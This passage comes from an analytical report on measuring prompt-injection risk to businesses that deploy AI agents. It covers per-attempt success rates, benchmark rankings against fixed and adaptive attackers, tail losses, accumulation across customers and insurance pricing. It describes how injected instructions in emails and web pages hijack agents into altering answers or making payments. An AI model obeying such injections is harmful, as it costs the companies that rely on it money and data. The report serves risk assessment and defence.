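| 0.01% | 0.15% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 6,931 |

If a vendor cuts the success rate from 1% to 0.1%, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same even chance of success. This mainly helps a company that blocks attackers early. No rate above zero makes an agent immune, because the chance of at least one success approaches 100% as the attempts add up.

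### Do published results fit the formula?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 allows a rough check, because it gives success rates on the Gray Swan benchmark for both one and 15 attempts.

| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, by the formula | 15 attempts, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 8.6% | 6.5% |

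The formula's result is too high each time. For Fable 5.1, rounding explains the gap: the rate before rounding was 0.07%, which gives 1.05%, consistent with the reported figure. Rounding can't explain the other two gaps. The lowest rates that round to the published ones are 0.35% and 0.55%, and the formula gives 5.1% and 7.9% for those, which is still too high.

The most likely reason, as in CAISI's results, is that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. If nine out of ten scenarios are unbreakable and the tenth fails in 6% of attempts, the average rate is 0.6%, the same as Fable 5's. After 15 attempts at each, the weak scenario has a 60% chance of having failed at least once, so the average chance across all ten is 6.0%. If all ten had failed at a rate of 0.6%, it would be 8.6%. After 100 attempts at each, the two figures are 10% and 45%. Applying the formula to an average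 overstates the result because further attempts at a scenario that has already failed add nothing to the count.

The card's other figures for Fable 5 also suggest that some scenarios were more vulnerable than others. They imply that attacks succeeded in about 1.25% of all runs, about twice the published 0.6%. That could happen if the published rate weights each scenario equally and the more vulnerable scenarios had more attacks.

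The computer-use test shows the unevenness more clearly. Shade succeeded in 2.5% of its attempts against Fable 5. If Fable 5 had been equally vulnerable in all 14 scenarios, Shade would have had a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in only six. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, Opus 5 failed in about 100 of 2,800 attempts, and all of those failures were in four scenarios. Shade may have caused some of this clustering by repeating attacks that worked.

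An average like this can mislead a buyer in either direction. At Opus 5's overall rate in that test, 3.57%, an attacker would need about 19 tries for an even chance of success. In the four weak scenarios, the rate was about 12.5%, so six tries would be enough. In the other ten, none of 200 tries succeeded. A buyer whose agent does work like that in the four weak scenarios faces a far greater risk than the average suggests, and Anthropic doesn't say which four they were.

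### Why failures keep turning up

Differences in difficulty also affect what happens over thousands of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data from jailbreaks in which attackers repeatedly tried 159 harmful prompts on several leading models. For each prompt, the chance that the model was still resisting fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts, but the average across all the prompts fell much more slowly.

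The weak prompts succeed early. After that, the prompts still unbroken are increasingly those with tiny success rates, so progress slows. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if enough prompts have success rates close to zero, the average follows a power law. Once most prompts have succeeded, the share still unbroken after *k* attempts is roughly:

*a* × *k*^(−*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the attack. If *b* is 0.3, for example, every tenfold increase in attempts halves the unbroken share. A model that resists 40% of prompts after 100 attempts would resist 20% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000. If a tester stops at any of these points, some of the scenarios that look safe would fail with more attempts. Llama 3 8B, a small model, didn't follow the power law because every prompt worked on it within the attempts allowed, so no hard prompts remained to slow the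 decline in the unbroken share.

Testers can also predict too few failures. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict jailbreak success after 1,000 attempts from only 100. The simple method puts each request's measured success rate into the formula, so a request that never succeeded in 100 attempts gets a rate of zero and is predicted never to succeed. This method's predictions were 12 percentage points too low on average. In one case, it predicted that 77% of requests would succeed, and the true figure was 93%.

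Feng and colleagues did better by fitting a smooth distribution to the success rates, which allows for requests that are hard but not impossible. This cut the average error to 1.7 points. They also found that one attack method had a lower success rate than another at first but overtook it within 15 attempts, so a single-attempt rate may not show which attacker is more dangerous. They tested only jailbreaks on two fairly weak models, so a buyer can't apply their fitted numbers to an agent. A vendor can spare buyers much of this guesswork by publishing the rate per scenario at several attempt budgets, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.

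### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

Some failures are too rare to appear in any test of practical size. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out that if over a billion people run agents all the time, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance can still happen often. That is a serious problem for the vendor, but a single company whose agent reads 50,000 emails a year would have only a 0.005% chance of seeing such a failure that year, if failures occur at random.

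Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate rare failures from a small test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure the probability that each test question produces a bad answer, which may be tiny, rather than just recording whether it did. They then take the ten riskiest questions and plot each one's risk against how rare questions that risky are. On a suitable scale the points lie close to a straight line, and extending the line forecasts the risk of the riskiest question in a much larger set.

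One experiment used 900 questions to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be. For misuse, such as requests for help with dangerous chemicals, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That accuracy is useful to a developer deciding what to fix, but much less useful to a risk owner, because if the forecast is one loss in ten years, the true rate could be anywhere from one a year to one a century.

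The method also assumes that the questions people ask after release resemble those in the test, and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both limits. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts that had been marked as toxic. They forecast the highest chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

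Schwarzer and Niekum show that this kind of error is likely when the test lacks a rare type of input. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts will contain about 100. If a model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on the rare ones, no forecasting method can make up for their absence from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to fail more predictably, which worked well in two artificial settings.

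Prompt injection is hard to forecast this way because attackers deliberately search for the rare inputs that work, as Rehberger did with Claude Code. These forecasts are more useful for crude attacks that thousands of people copy unchanged.

### From attacks to money

Even a perfect success rate would be only one part of an estimate of loss. The average loss in a year is roughly:

number of attacks × chance of success × chance of harm given success × size of harm

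Suppose the invoice agent receives 200 injection attempts a year and 0.1% of them succeed. The bank or a colleague stops half of the resulting payments, and each payment that gets through costs £40,000. The average loss is 200 × 0.001 × 0.5 × £40,000, or £4,000 a year. Each attempt has a 0.05% chance of causing a loss, so the compounding formula gives a 9.5% chance of at least one loss in a year.

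| Term | What it depends on | Who can estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | How attractive and how reachable the company is | The buyer, roughly, from its own records of fraud |
| Chance of success | The model, its safeguards and the attacker's skill | The vendor, for the attacks it tested |
| Chance of harm given success | The agent's permissions and the company's checks | The buyer |
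| Size of harm | Payment limits, data held, contracts and fines | The buyer |

No vendor can supply the first, third or fourth term for a particular customer. A vendor may know how many attacks it detects across all its customers, but not how many one customer will receive next year. The first two terms must also use matching units. If the first term counts emails, the second must be a rate per attempt, but it must be a rate per scenario with 15 attempts if the first counts criminals who each get 15 tries.

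The best public evidence on the number of attacks comes from the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases and found about 12,000 injections on 9,676 pages, or one page in about 124,000. Site operators had planted four fifths of them, often to confuse or identify AI bots. The most common type was an instruction to return random numbers. In tests, small models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, and about 1% of the time or less when they received it with its structure intact.

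In April 2026 Google reported similar findings from its own search of the web. Most of the injections were pranks, advertising or attempts to keep bots away, and the few that tried to steal data were crude. But malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, so an estimate of the number of attacks can go out of date as quickly as a success rate.

These studies suggest that an agent browsing random pages will rarely meet a dangerous injection. They don't cover email, where the finance director's risk lies, and a criminal won't choose pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues could find only injections that used phrases on their list. The company's own record of false invoices is probably a better guide to how many attacks to expect.

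Multiplying four averages can also give the wrong answer, because the terms may rise together. For example, half of all attackers might be clumsy, succeed 0.01% of the time and want £1,000, while the other half might be skilled, succeed 2% of the time and want £100,000. Multiplying the average success rate by the average sum gives a loss of about £508 per attack, but the true average is about £1,000 because the skilled attackers seek the larger sums.

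The £4,000 estimate is also very uncertain. If the number of attacks, the chance of success and the chance of harm could each be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about £150 to £108,000. A buyer should work with a range like this and find out which input would change the decision.

### Two products with the same average loss

The finance director's limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing more than £500,000 in a year. She can't tell from an average loss of £4,000 whether she is within that limit, because it depends on how the losses are spread.

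Suppose a company can choose between two agents. Agent A handles customer refunds, and attackers trick it ten times a year at a cost of $20,000 each time. Agent B has access to the whole customer database, and attackers trick it once in a hundred years at a cost of $20 million. With either agent, the company loses an average of $200,000 a year. Yet if both agents face the same number of attempts, Agent B's vendor could truthfully advertise an attack success rate 1,000 times lower.

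Banks and insurers use two measures to tell such cases apart. Value at risk is the threshold that a year's total loss will stay at or below with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the years that exceed that threshold, here the worst 5%.

| Measure, over one year | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Value at risk, 95% | $200,000 | $0 |
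| Expected shortfall, 95% | $200,000 | $4 million |
| Value at risk, 99.9% | $200,000 | $20 million |

Agent B's value at risk at 95% is zero because 99% of its years pass without a loss. Its worst 5% of years consist of 1% with a loss of $20 million and 4% with none, which average $4 million. (The table assumes exactly ten losses a year for agent A. If the number varies at random around ten, its value at risk at 95% rises to about $300,000, which doesn't change the comparison.)

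Value at risk at 95% makes agent B look perfectly safe because it ignores the size of losses in the worst 5% of years. If the rare loss were $2 billion, value at risk would stay the same, but expected shortfall would rise to $400 million. The finance director's limit also uses value at risk, but at 99.9%, where it must not exceed £500,000. Agent A would meet a limit like that, but agent B would not.

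Expected shortfall is the better measure of tail risk, the risk from rare losses so large that an average hides them. But calculating it requires an estimate of the rare loss, which is the hardest figure to get. A company that uses agent B for ten years has a 90% chance of seeing no losses. It could easily conclude from its own records that B is the safer choice, even though one bad year could put it out of business. A company with billions in reserve could reasonably have no preference between the two agents.

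### Cyber losses have heavy tails

Real cyber losses look more like agent B's than agent A's. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the size grows. Very large values are then rare, but common enough to make up most of the total. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* gives fire insurance claims as an example.

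Carrier Management (2025) reports on a study of thousands of cyber claims that ranged from less than $1,000 to more than $500 million. Eight exceeded $100 million. Cyentia Institute's *2025 Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which covers publicly known incidents, puts the median loss at almost $3 million, 15 times as much as in 2008. According to FIR Risk's *150,000 Incidents Prove Time Is the Variable That Matters*, one loss in 20 in the same study was above $32 million. A company that had planned for the median loss would be badly short of money after a loss that large.

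*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used insurance claims for 2020 to 2024 to identify more than 150 events that each hit several companies at once. The number of victims served as a stand-in for the total loss. Events with ten times as many victims were only five to seven times as rare.

If losses grow in proportion to the number of victims, events in each tenfold size range cause 1.4 to 2 times as much total loss as events in the range below. The few largest events then cost more than all the small ones together, and the average loss from past years will usually be too low an estimate until the next huge event occurs. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times as large as the biggest of those five years would happen about once in 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion. This estimate extrapolates far beyond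 five years of claims, and they describe the power law as plausible but not proven.

None of these figures is specific to prompt injection. They are probably a fairly good guide to the size of a loss, because a stolen database costs a company about the same however the thief got in. They don't show how often prompt injection will cause a loss, since few of these losses involved a hijacked agent. For some agents, a buyer can prevent the largest losses with a fixed limit, such as the daily cap on refunds described earlier.

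### When every customer has the same weakness

If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious loss each year, and the losses are independent, about ten companies will have one in a typical year, and the number will be between 3 and 19 in more than 99% of years. If all 1,000 instead use the same model and a single attack would work on all of them, there will be no losses in about 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 losses in the other year. The average is still ten losses a year, but the group now has the same kind of risk as agent B. This is why accumulation worries insurers, who cover many companies at once.

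One person's idea can cause losses at many companies, and the attacker may not have to choose a victim. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise all the agents it works on when they summarise the mail. In the Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that one contestant had written all 63 attacks in the family that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

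An attack's results at different customers are neither independent nor always the same. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again, but many failed. Even with a 50% chance of success at each company, one email sent to 1,000 companies would hijack about 500 agents.

Other shared technology has already caused losses on this scale. In the claims that Henderson and colleagues studied, four events cost roughly $1 billion or more each, and all four began at a supplier with many customers. One was the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024. The others involved the file-transfer program MOVEit, the US medical payments firm Change Healthcare and the car-dealer software provider CDK Global. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition* puts the median cost of extreme incidents with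 several victims at $90 million.

A single buyer's chance of being hit is 1% in both versions of the example, but accumulation can make the loss worse. After a shared attack, the specialists who investigate break-ins will be busy, the vendor may switch off the agent for everyone, and a vendor facing 1,000 claims may be unable to pay them all.

A large buyer also faces accumulation among its own agents. If a company runs 200 agents on one model, their risks aren't independent, because one email sent to every department could hijack many of them at once. Moving half of them to another vendor's model would help, but less than the company might expect, because the strongest attacks in the competition often worked on other vendors' models too.

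## Do rankings of models mislead the people who own the risk?

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks, both with fixed injections and with an attacker that could adapt. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, tied for second place against the fixed injections but came last against the adaptive attacker. Most of the injections in the paper's collection came from real web pages that a browser agent had read in ordinary use. In the adaptive test, when an injection failed, one AI model analyzed the failure and another rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts at each task.

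The table shows the share of tasks in which the attack succeeded. The last two columns separate adapted attacks that aim to alter the answer the user receives from those that aim to change something in an application, such as a file or a message.

| Agent | Fixed attack (rank) | Adapted attack (rank) | Adapted: alters an answer | Adapted: changes an application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% (4) | 30.66% (1) | 40.57% | 7.90% |
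| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% (1) | 65.23% (2) | 81.43% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% (2=) | 78.81% (3) | 86.00% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% (5=) | 92.87% (4) | 96.86% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% (7) | 93.55% (5) | 98.00% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% (5=) | 95.02% (6) | 96.86% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% (2=) | 95.41% (7) | 97.00% | 91.41% |

Part of the first ranking is noise, since first-place GPT-5.5 failed five tasks and second-place Kimi K2 failed six. But Sonnet 5 failed 21, which is probably too many to be chance. A buyer with only the fixed results would have had reasonable statistical grounds to prefer Kimi K2 to Sonnet 5.

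The choice of model also matters more for some agent jobs than for others. Kimi K2 did a little over twice as badly as Sonnet 5 when the attacker wanted to alter an answer, and almost 12 times as badly when the attacker wanted to change an application. The second comparison is the one relevant to the finance director, because a payment is a change in an application.

The attacker beat all seven agents on 284 tasks. Sonnet 5, the best agent, failed on 314 tasks, so for about 90% of its failures, switching to any of the other six wouldn't have helped.

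Chen and colleagues ran a third test, again with unadapted injections, in which another model judged whether the agent had obeyed them. Sonnet 5 obeyed on at least 19.74% of pages, even though it identified the same injections as attacks when asked separately. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.5 was 1.97%. Sonnet 5's rate was about ten times its rate in the first test, which used a fixed check for each attacker's goal and a different sample of pages.

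### One vendor, five tests

The order also changes within a single company's products. The figures below come from Anthropic's September card introducing Fable 5.1. They are success rates per attempt, with probes off unless marked otherwise.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older Shade | 9.26% | 9.70% | 2.68% | 0.3% |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 56.87% | 86.87% | 90.93% | 19.47% |
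| Coding, stronger Shade, probes on | 12.80% | 34.09% | 18.21% | 15.76% |
| Computer use, Shade | 0.07% | 2.50% | 0.18% | 2.25% |
| Browser | 2.64% | 6.04% | 2.09% | 0.28% |

On the same 40 scenarios, Opus 5 came second against the older coding attacker and last against the stronger one. Switching the probes on moved Fable 5.1 ahead of Sonnet 5. But Fable 5 came last in four of the five tests, so a buyer could fairly conclude that it was the weakest of the four models.

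### Scores that move while the model stays the same

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic's reported rate of successful attacks on Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% on the Gray Swan benchmark. Over the same period, the benchmark grew from 28 to 37 scenarios and gained 670 attacks, and the results began to include answers from fallback models.

Anthropic doesn't say how much each change contributed. If the original 28 scenarios still averaged 2.0%, the nine new ones would have to average about 13.5% to produce the new score. That is possible, since no vendor has had time to train against the attacks in new scenarios.

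The coding test offers a cleaner comparison. Opus 5's rate against the older Shade rose from 0.56% of attempts in July to 2.68% in September, while Sonnet 5's stayed at 0.3%. Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks. Opus 5 did, and the older Opus 4.8 answered 57% of its requests. In July, Opus 4.8 had failed in 7.03% of attempts with probes off, so its answers could account for the whole rise. (The 2.09% quoted earlier for Opus 4.8 matches its rate with probes on, so fallbacks may also explain more of Fable 5's rise than that comparison suggested.)

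The ratio between two models' success rates can also change. In July, Anthropic wrote that attackers were 10 times as likely to succeed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 20.0%, as against Opus 5. In September, OpenAI's card reported 27.0% for Sol on a nearly identical version of the enlarged benchmark. Compared with 4.8% for Opus 5, that is a ratio of less than six. The two companies tested under different conditions, so the new ratio is rough, but a buyer who put "10 times" in a procurement memo should probably remove it.

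### The bias against models that took part

Suppose two models are equally robust, and each has 20 weak points. Contestants spend three weeks attacking only the first model and find ten of its weak points. If a tester then builds a benchmark from those ten attacks, the first model will score badly. The second will fail only where it shares a weakness with the first, so the ranking would show a wide gap between two equally robust models.

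Gray Swan's benchmark has a milder form of this problem, so Anthropic's September card leaves out models that took part. In July, Anthropic still included a result for one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a warning that it wasn't directly comparable. Some bias may remain, because a successor can inherit weak points from a model that took part.

### What relative figures do to judgement

On the September version of the benchmark, attackers beat Fable 5 in 6.5% of cases within 15 attempts and Fable 5.1 in 1.0%. A vendor could describe that improvement in several ways, all of them accurate:

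- Successful attacks fell by 85%.
- The old model was 6.5 times as easy to beat.
- The success rate fell by 5.5 percentage points.
- Resistance rose from 93.5% to 99.0%.
- For every 18 scenarios attacked, one fewer fails.

Medical researchers have tested how such wording affects people. Akl, Oxman and colleagues reviewed these studies for the medical research network Cochrane in *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*. They conclude that people may perceive a relative reduction, such as the 85% above, as larger than the same change expressed in percentage points, and that the relative figure is more likely to persuade them. They rate the evidence as moderate, and none of the comparisons measured what people did afterwards.

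Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from being misled by how a risk is presented. In a trial described in *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, 68% of general practitioners said they would take a drug that cut their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%. Only 18% of a second group said yes when the same drug was described as raising their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%.

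AI vendors use both formats. Anthropic's "10 times" resembles the first question to the doctors, and OpenAI's resistance score of 99.79% resembles the second. The same amount of progress could look much larger in one company's card than in the other's. Nobody seems to have run such a trial on people who buy security products, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to respond differently from doctors.

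The simple remedy is to report both of the rates being compared. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, a trial about statins, cites a review in which people judged a treatment more accurately when they saw the rates with and without it. For Fable 5.1, that means "from 6.5% to 1.0% within 15 attempts", and Anthropic published both figures.

With both rates, the finance director can estimate her own risk. Suppose one attacker a year goes after a payment of more than £500,000 and gets 15 tries, and the bank stops half of the payments that go wrong. Moving from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 would cut her chance of that loss from about 3.3% to 0.5%. The reduction is well worth having, but the remaining risk is still five times her limit of 1 in 1,000.

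In medicine, *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* notes, relative figures tend to be more consistent than absolute ones, so a doctor can often apply "half the risk" to a patient whose own risk is unusually high or low. The ratios between models' prompt injection success rates are not stable in this way. Fable 5.1 had about a fifth of Opus 5's success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark, more than three times its rate against the older Shade attacker, and less than two thirds of its rate against the stronger one. A buyer can't apply any of these ratios to a different attacker.

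### Ranks in a risk matrix

Many companies record risks in a matrix, a grid that grades each risk by likelihood and impact and colours the result green, amber or red. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), people recommend matrices especially when there is little or no data, as is the case with prompt injection.

The risk analyst Anthony Cox showed that a risk matrix can give very different risks the same grade, and can even grade a small risk above a large one. Suppose a company multiplies a likelihood score by an impact score. Likelihood scores 1 below 1% a year, 2 up to 10%, and 3 above that. Impact scores 1 below £10,000, 2 up to £1 million, and 3 above that.

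| Agent | Chance of a loss in a year | Size of loss | Matrix score | Average annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 12% | £12,000 | 3 × 2 = 6 | £1,440 |
| Supplier payments | 0.9% | £5 million | 1 × 3 = 3 | £45,000 |

The refund agent's score is twice the payment agent's, although the payment agent's average loss is 31 times as large. The payment agent's score would stay the same even if the possible loss were £500 million.

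Errors like this are most likely when the unlikely risks are also the severe ones. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, notes that this pattern is common and that ranking risks at random can then work better than using the matrix. Companies that use agents may create this pattern by giving the most sensitive work to the model with the best security score.

A rank makes the problem worse because it contains no rate. If a committee reads "first of seven" and writes "low likelihood", it has graded Sonnet 5's rate of 30.66% as low. A company that has to use a risk matrix should define each grade by a probability and a sum of money, then estimate both to fill in the matrix.

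### Rankings from companies that sell protection

Security companies publish rankings too. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests 22 models on professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, with attacks modelled on ones the company's researchers have discovered. Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon (4.3%), GPT-6 Astra (7.6%), and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5 (both 10.0%). Grok 4.5 came last at 91.4%.

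PromptArmor reports a margin of error beside each score, which few vendors do. The margin is ±2.2 points for Carbon and ±2.9 for Argon, so the order of the top two could easily be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with about 210 results per model, which would mean five successful attacks on Carbon and nine on Argon. The gap between Carbon and the two Claude models is too large to dismiss as chance.

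Astra finished ahead of Opus 5 in FrontierBreach, though within the margin of error, and behind it on the Gray Swan benchmark. Other sellers' results differ more. Taktile (2026), which sells a layer that tags untrusted content in underwriting, tested 16 models on that task in June. OpenAI's models resisted 99.6% of injections on average and Google's 85.3%, and Taktile concluded that the provider predicts vulnerability better than the model's tier or generation. But in FrontierBreach, Google's newest models took the top two places. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026), published by the security company Alice, reports that every frontier model tested failed in most of 147 workplace scenarios.

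A model's brand looks like a poor guide to how often it fails. In FrontierBreach, Grok 4.7 failed about a third as often as Grok 4.5, but Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro failed more often than Kimi K3, at 50.0% against 31.4%.

A company that sells protection benefits from high attack success rates. PromptArmor advertises "leading" rates and says its benchmark is the only known one to record any success against Carbon. Its commercial interest is a reason to doubt that its scenarios are typical, but doesn't make the successes false. It is a weaker reason to doubt its ranking of models, because a security company has little to gain from favouring Google over OpenAI, whereas a model vendor cares a great deal about who comes first. A buyer might therefore trust a security company's ranking more than its rates.

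A ranking can mislead buyers when it includes the tester's own product. BrowseSafe++, written in part by researchers at the AI search company Perplexity, trains a detector to spot injections. The detector came first on the paper's own test, with an F1 score of 98.29 on ordinary web pages against 91.55 for GPT-6 Astra, the best general model. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The detector had an advantage because its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages. The order of the general models also depended on what the buyer wants from a detector. Astra had the best F1 but raised false alarms on about 14% of clean pages, compared with 4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

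### Good headlines and worse results

Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, make a more serious complaint about vendors. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and they accuse Anthropic of reporting this and other regressions quietly, beneath a reassuring headline.

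The card's own summary partly supports this criticism. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, with coding and computer-use scores between the two, then highlighted the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. A score between those of two earlier models is worse than one of them, but a hurried reader will remember "best". Still, Anthropic included the weaker results in the summary, and Simula credits it with disclosing more than its competitors do about how its models compare with others. Simula found similar regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and considers the problem industry-wide.

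A vendor can also choose the group in which its product comes first. In September Anthropic called Fable 5.1 its "most robust Fable-class model to date". That was true, since Fable 5.1 matched or beat Fable 5 in every test. But a few pages later Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5, which is outside that class, did better in coding and in the browser when both models ran without safeguards.

### What rankings are good for

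A buyer who can accept the worst an agent might do still has to choose a model, and may find two that do the work equally well at a similar price. Adapted attacks succeeded 7.90% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 91.41% of the time against Kimi K2, which is a strong reason to choose Sonnet 5 of the two, even though neither is safe.

Rankings also give some indication of how much effort an attack takes. In July, Anthropic reported that a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, while 15 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time. An attacker using those attacks would need more than 15 tries at Opus 5 to match the success rate of one try at GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference matters most to a company that blocks attackers early.

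Rankings can also affect what vendors publish. In a comparison of safety documents from June 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection tests on four surfaces, OpenAI and Meta on one each, and Google on none. Anthropic's disclosures led to a headline about a browser agent that attackers hijacked 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. If buyers penalize a vendor for a bad result but not for publishing nothing, vendors will learn to publish less. Buyers can counter this by ranking a vendor last until it publishes figures. By the autumn Google was publishing adaptive results for its models, including unflattering ones, though it isn't clear that buyers influenced this.

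Outside testers can fill some of the gaps. According to VentureBeat, the testing company Promptfoo found that the success rate of jailbreaks against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% in longer conversations. OpenAI's card had no equivalent figure.

Rankings can harm buyers as a group, because the accumulation of risk gets worse if they all choose the top-ranked model. That isn't a reason for any single company to buy a weaker product.

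### When should a rank sway a buyer?

A rank deserves weight in a purchase under these conditions:

1. The buyer could bear the worst loss with either model, because something outside the model limits it.
2. The same tester attacked both models with the same number of tries, and either adapted the attacks to each model separately or developed them on neither.
3. The test covers the surface the agent will use and the kind of harm the buyer fears.
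4. The gap is well outside the margin of error and persists against a stronger attacker.
5. The buyer will run the version that the tester attacked, with the same safeguards.

Suppose the finance director is choosing between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 for an agent that will work through a browser. The BrowseSafe++ results meet the second condition, and the figures for attacks that change an application come close to meeting the third. The percentages are consistent with 23 failures for Sonnet 5 and 83 for GPT-5.5 in 291 tasks, a gap far too wide to be chance. However, GPT-5.5 did better against the fixed attacks. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.5, so she would have to check the fifth condition before relying on the comparison.

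If Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 do the work equally well, she should prefer Sonnet 5. But nothing outside the model limits what the agent can pay yet, and until something does, Sonnet 5's 7.90% failure rate and GPT-5.5's 28.52% are both too high.

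## Can insurance price or carry the risk?

The finance director could also leave the agent as it is and pay an insurer to cover any losses. An actuary, who calculates an insurer's prices, would start much as she did, by multiplying the expected number of losses a year (frequency) by their average cost (severity). For her invoice agent, that was 0.1 losses a year at £40,000 each, or £4,000 a year.

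The actuary then adds a loading for uncertainty. Three of the inputs behind the £4,000 could each be three times too high or too low. If the true value of each is equally likely to be a third of the estimate, the estimate itself or three times the estimate, the average loss comes to about £12,000, because tripling an input adds more to the loss than cutting it to a third takes away. If expenses and profit take 40% of the premium, the insurer has to charge about £20,000.

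The insurer also needs capital to pay claims in unusually bad years, and its investors expect a return on that capital. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies that all use agent B from the earlier example, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $20 million. The average loss is $200,000 per company. If the losses are independent, the insurer can pay every claim in 199 years out of 200 by holding enough money for 19 losses. That is nine more than in an average year, so it needs $180 million in capital, and a 10% return on that adds $18,000 to each premium. If one attack would hit all 1,000 companies, the insurer needs enough money for 1,000 losses, and the same rate of return adds $1.98 million. The premium before expenses rises from $218,000 to $2.18 million, although the average loss hasn't changed.

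### Why 1,082 claims?

Actuaries prefer to estimate how often claims occur from an insurer's own claims rather than from guesses. By a classical standard, an insurer can rely on its claims alone if the resulting estimate has a 90% chance of being within 5% of the true frequency.

Suppose claims arrive independently at a steady rate, and the insurer should expect *n* of them. The actual number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is √*n*. About 90% of the time, it falls within 1.645 standard deviations of *n*. For that margin to equal 5% of *n*:

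1.645 × √*n* = 0.05 × *n*

√*n* = 1.645 / 0.05 = 32.9

*n* ≈ 1,082

If one policyholder in 100 makes a claim each year, the insurer has to cover about 108,000 companies for a year, or 10,800 for ten years. The agents will change long before the ten years are up. OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra after about eleven weeks.

The 1,082-claim standard covers only how often claims occur. To estimate total losses with the same precision, actuaries multiply that number by 1 + *c*², where *c* is the standard deviation of claim sizes divided by their average. If *c* is 3, the insurer needs 10,820 claims, and heavy-tailed losses can need far more. The standard also assumes that claims are independent, so an insurer that receives 500 claims from one attack can't count them as 500 separate observations.

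An insurer that settles for an estimate within 25% needs about 43 claims by the same calculation. An insurer can also give its own claims partial weight, commonly the square root of the number it has divided by the 1,082 needed for full weight. With 20 claims, that weight is √(20/1,082), or 14%, and the other 86% goes to an estimate from another source.

### Pricing without enough claims

Insurers have priced risks with very little data before. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, write that nuclear insurers once estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report of the time estimated one in 20,000. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in showing that insurers can price new risks, but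 the example still shows that a shortage of claims doesn't make pricing impossible.

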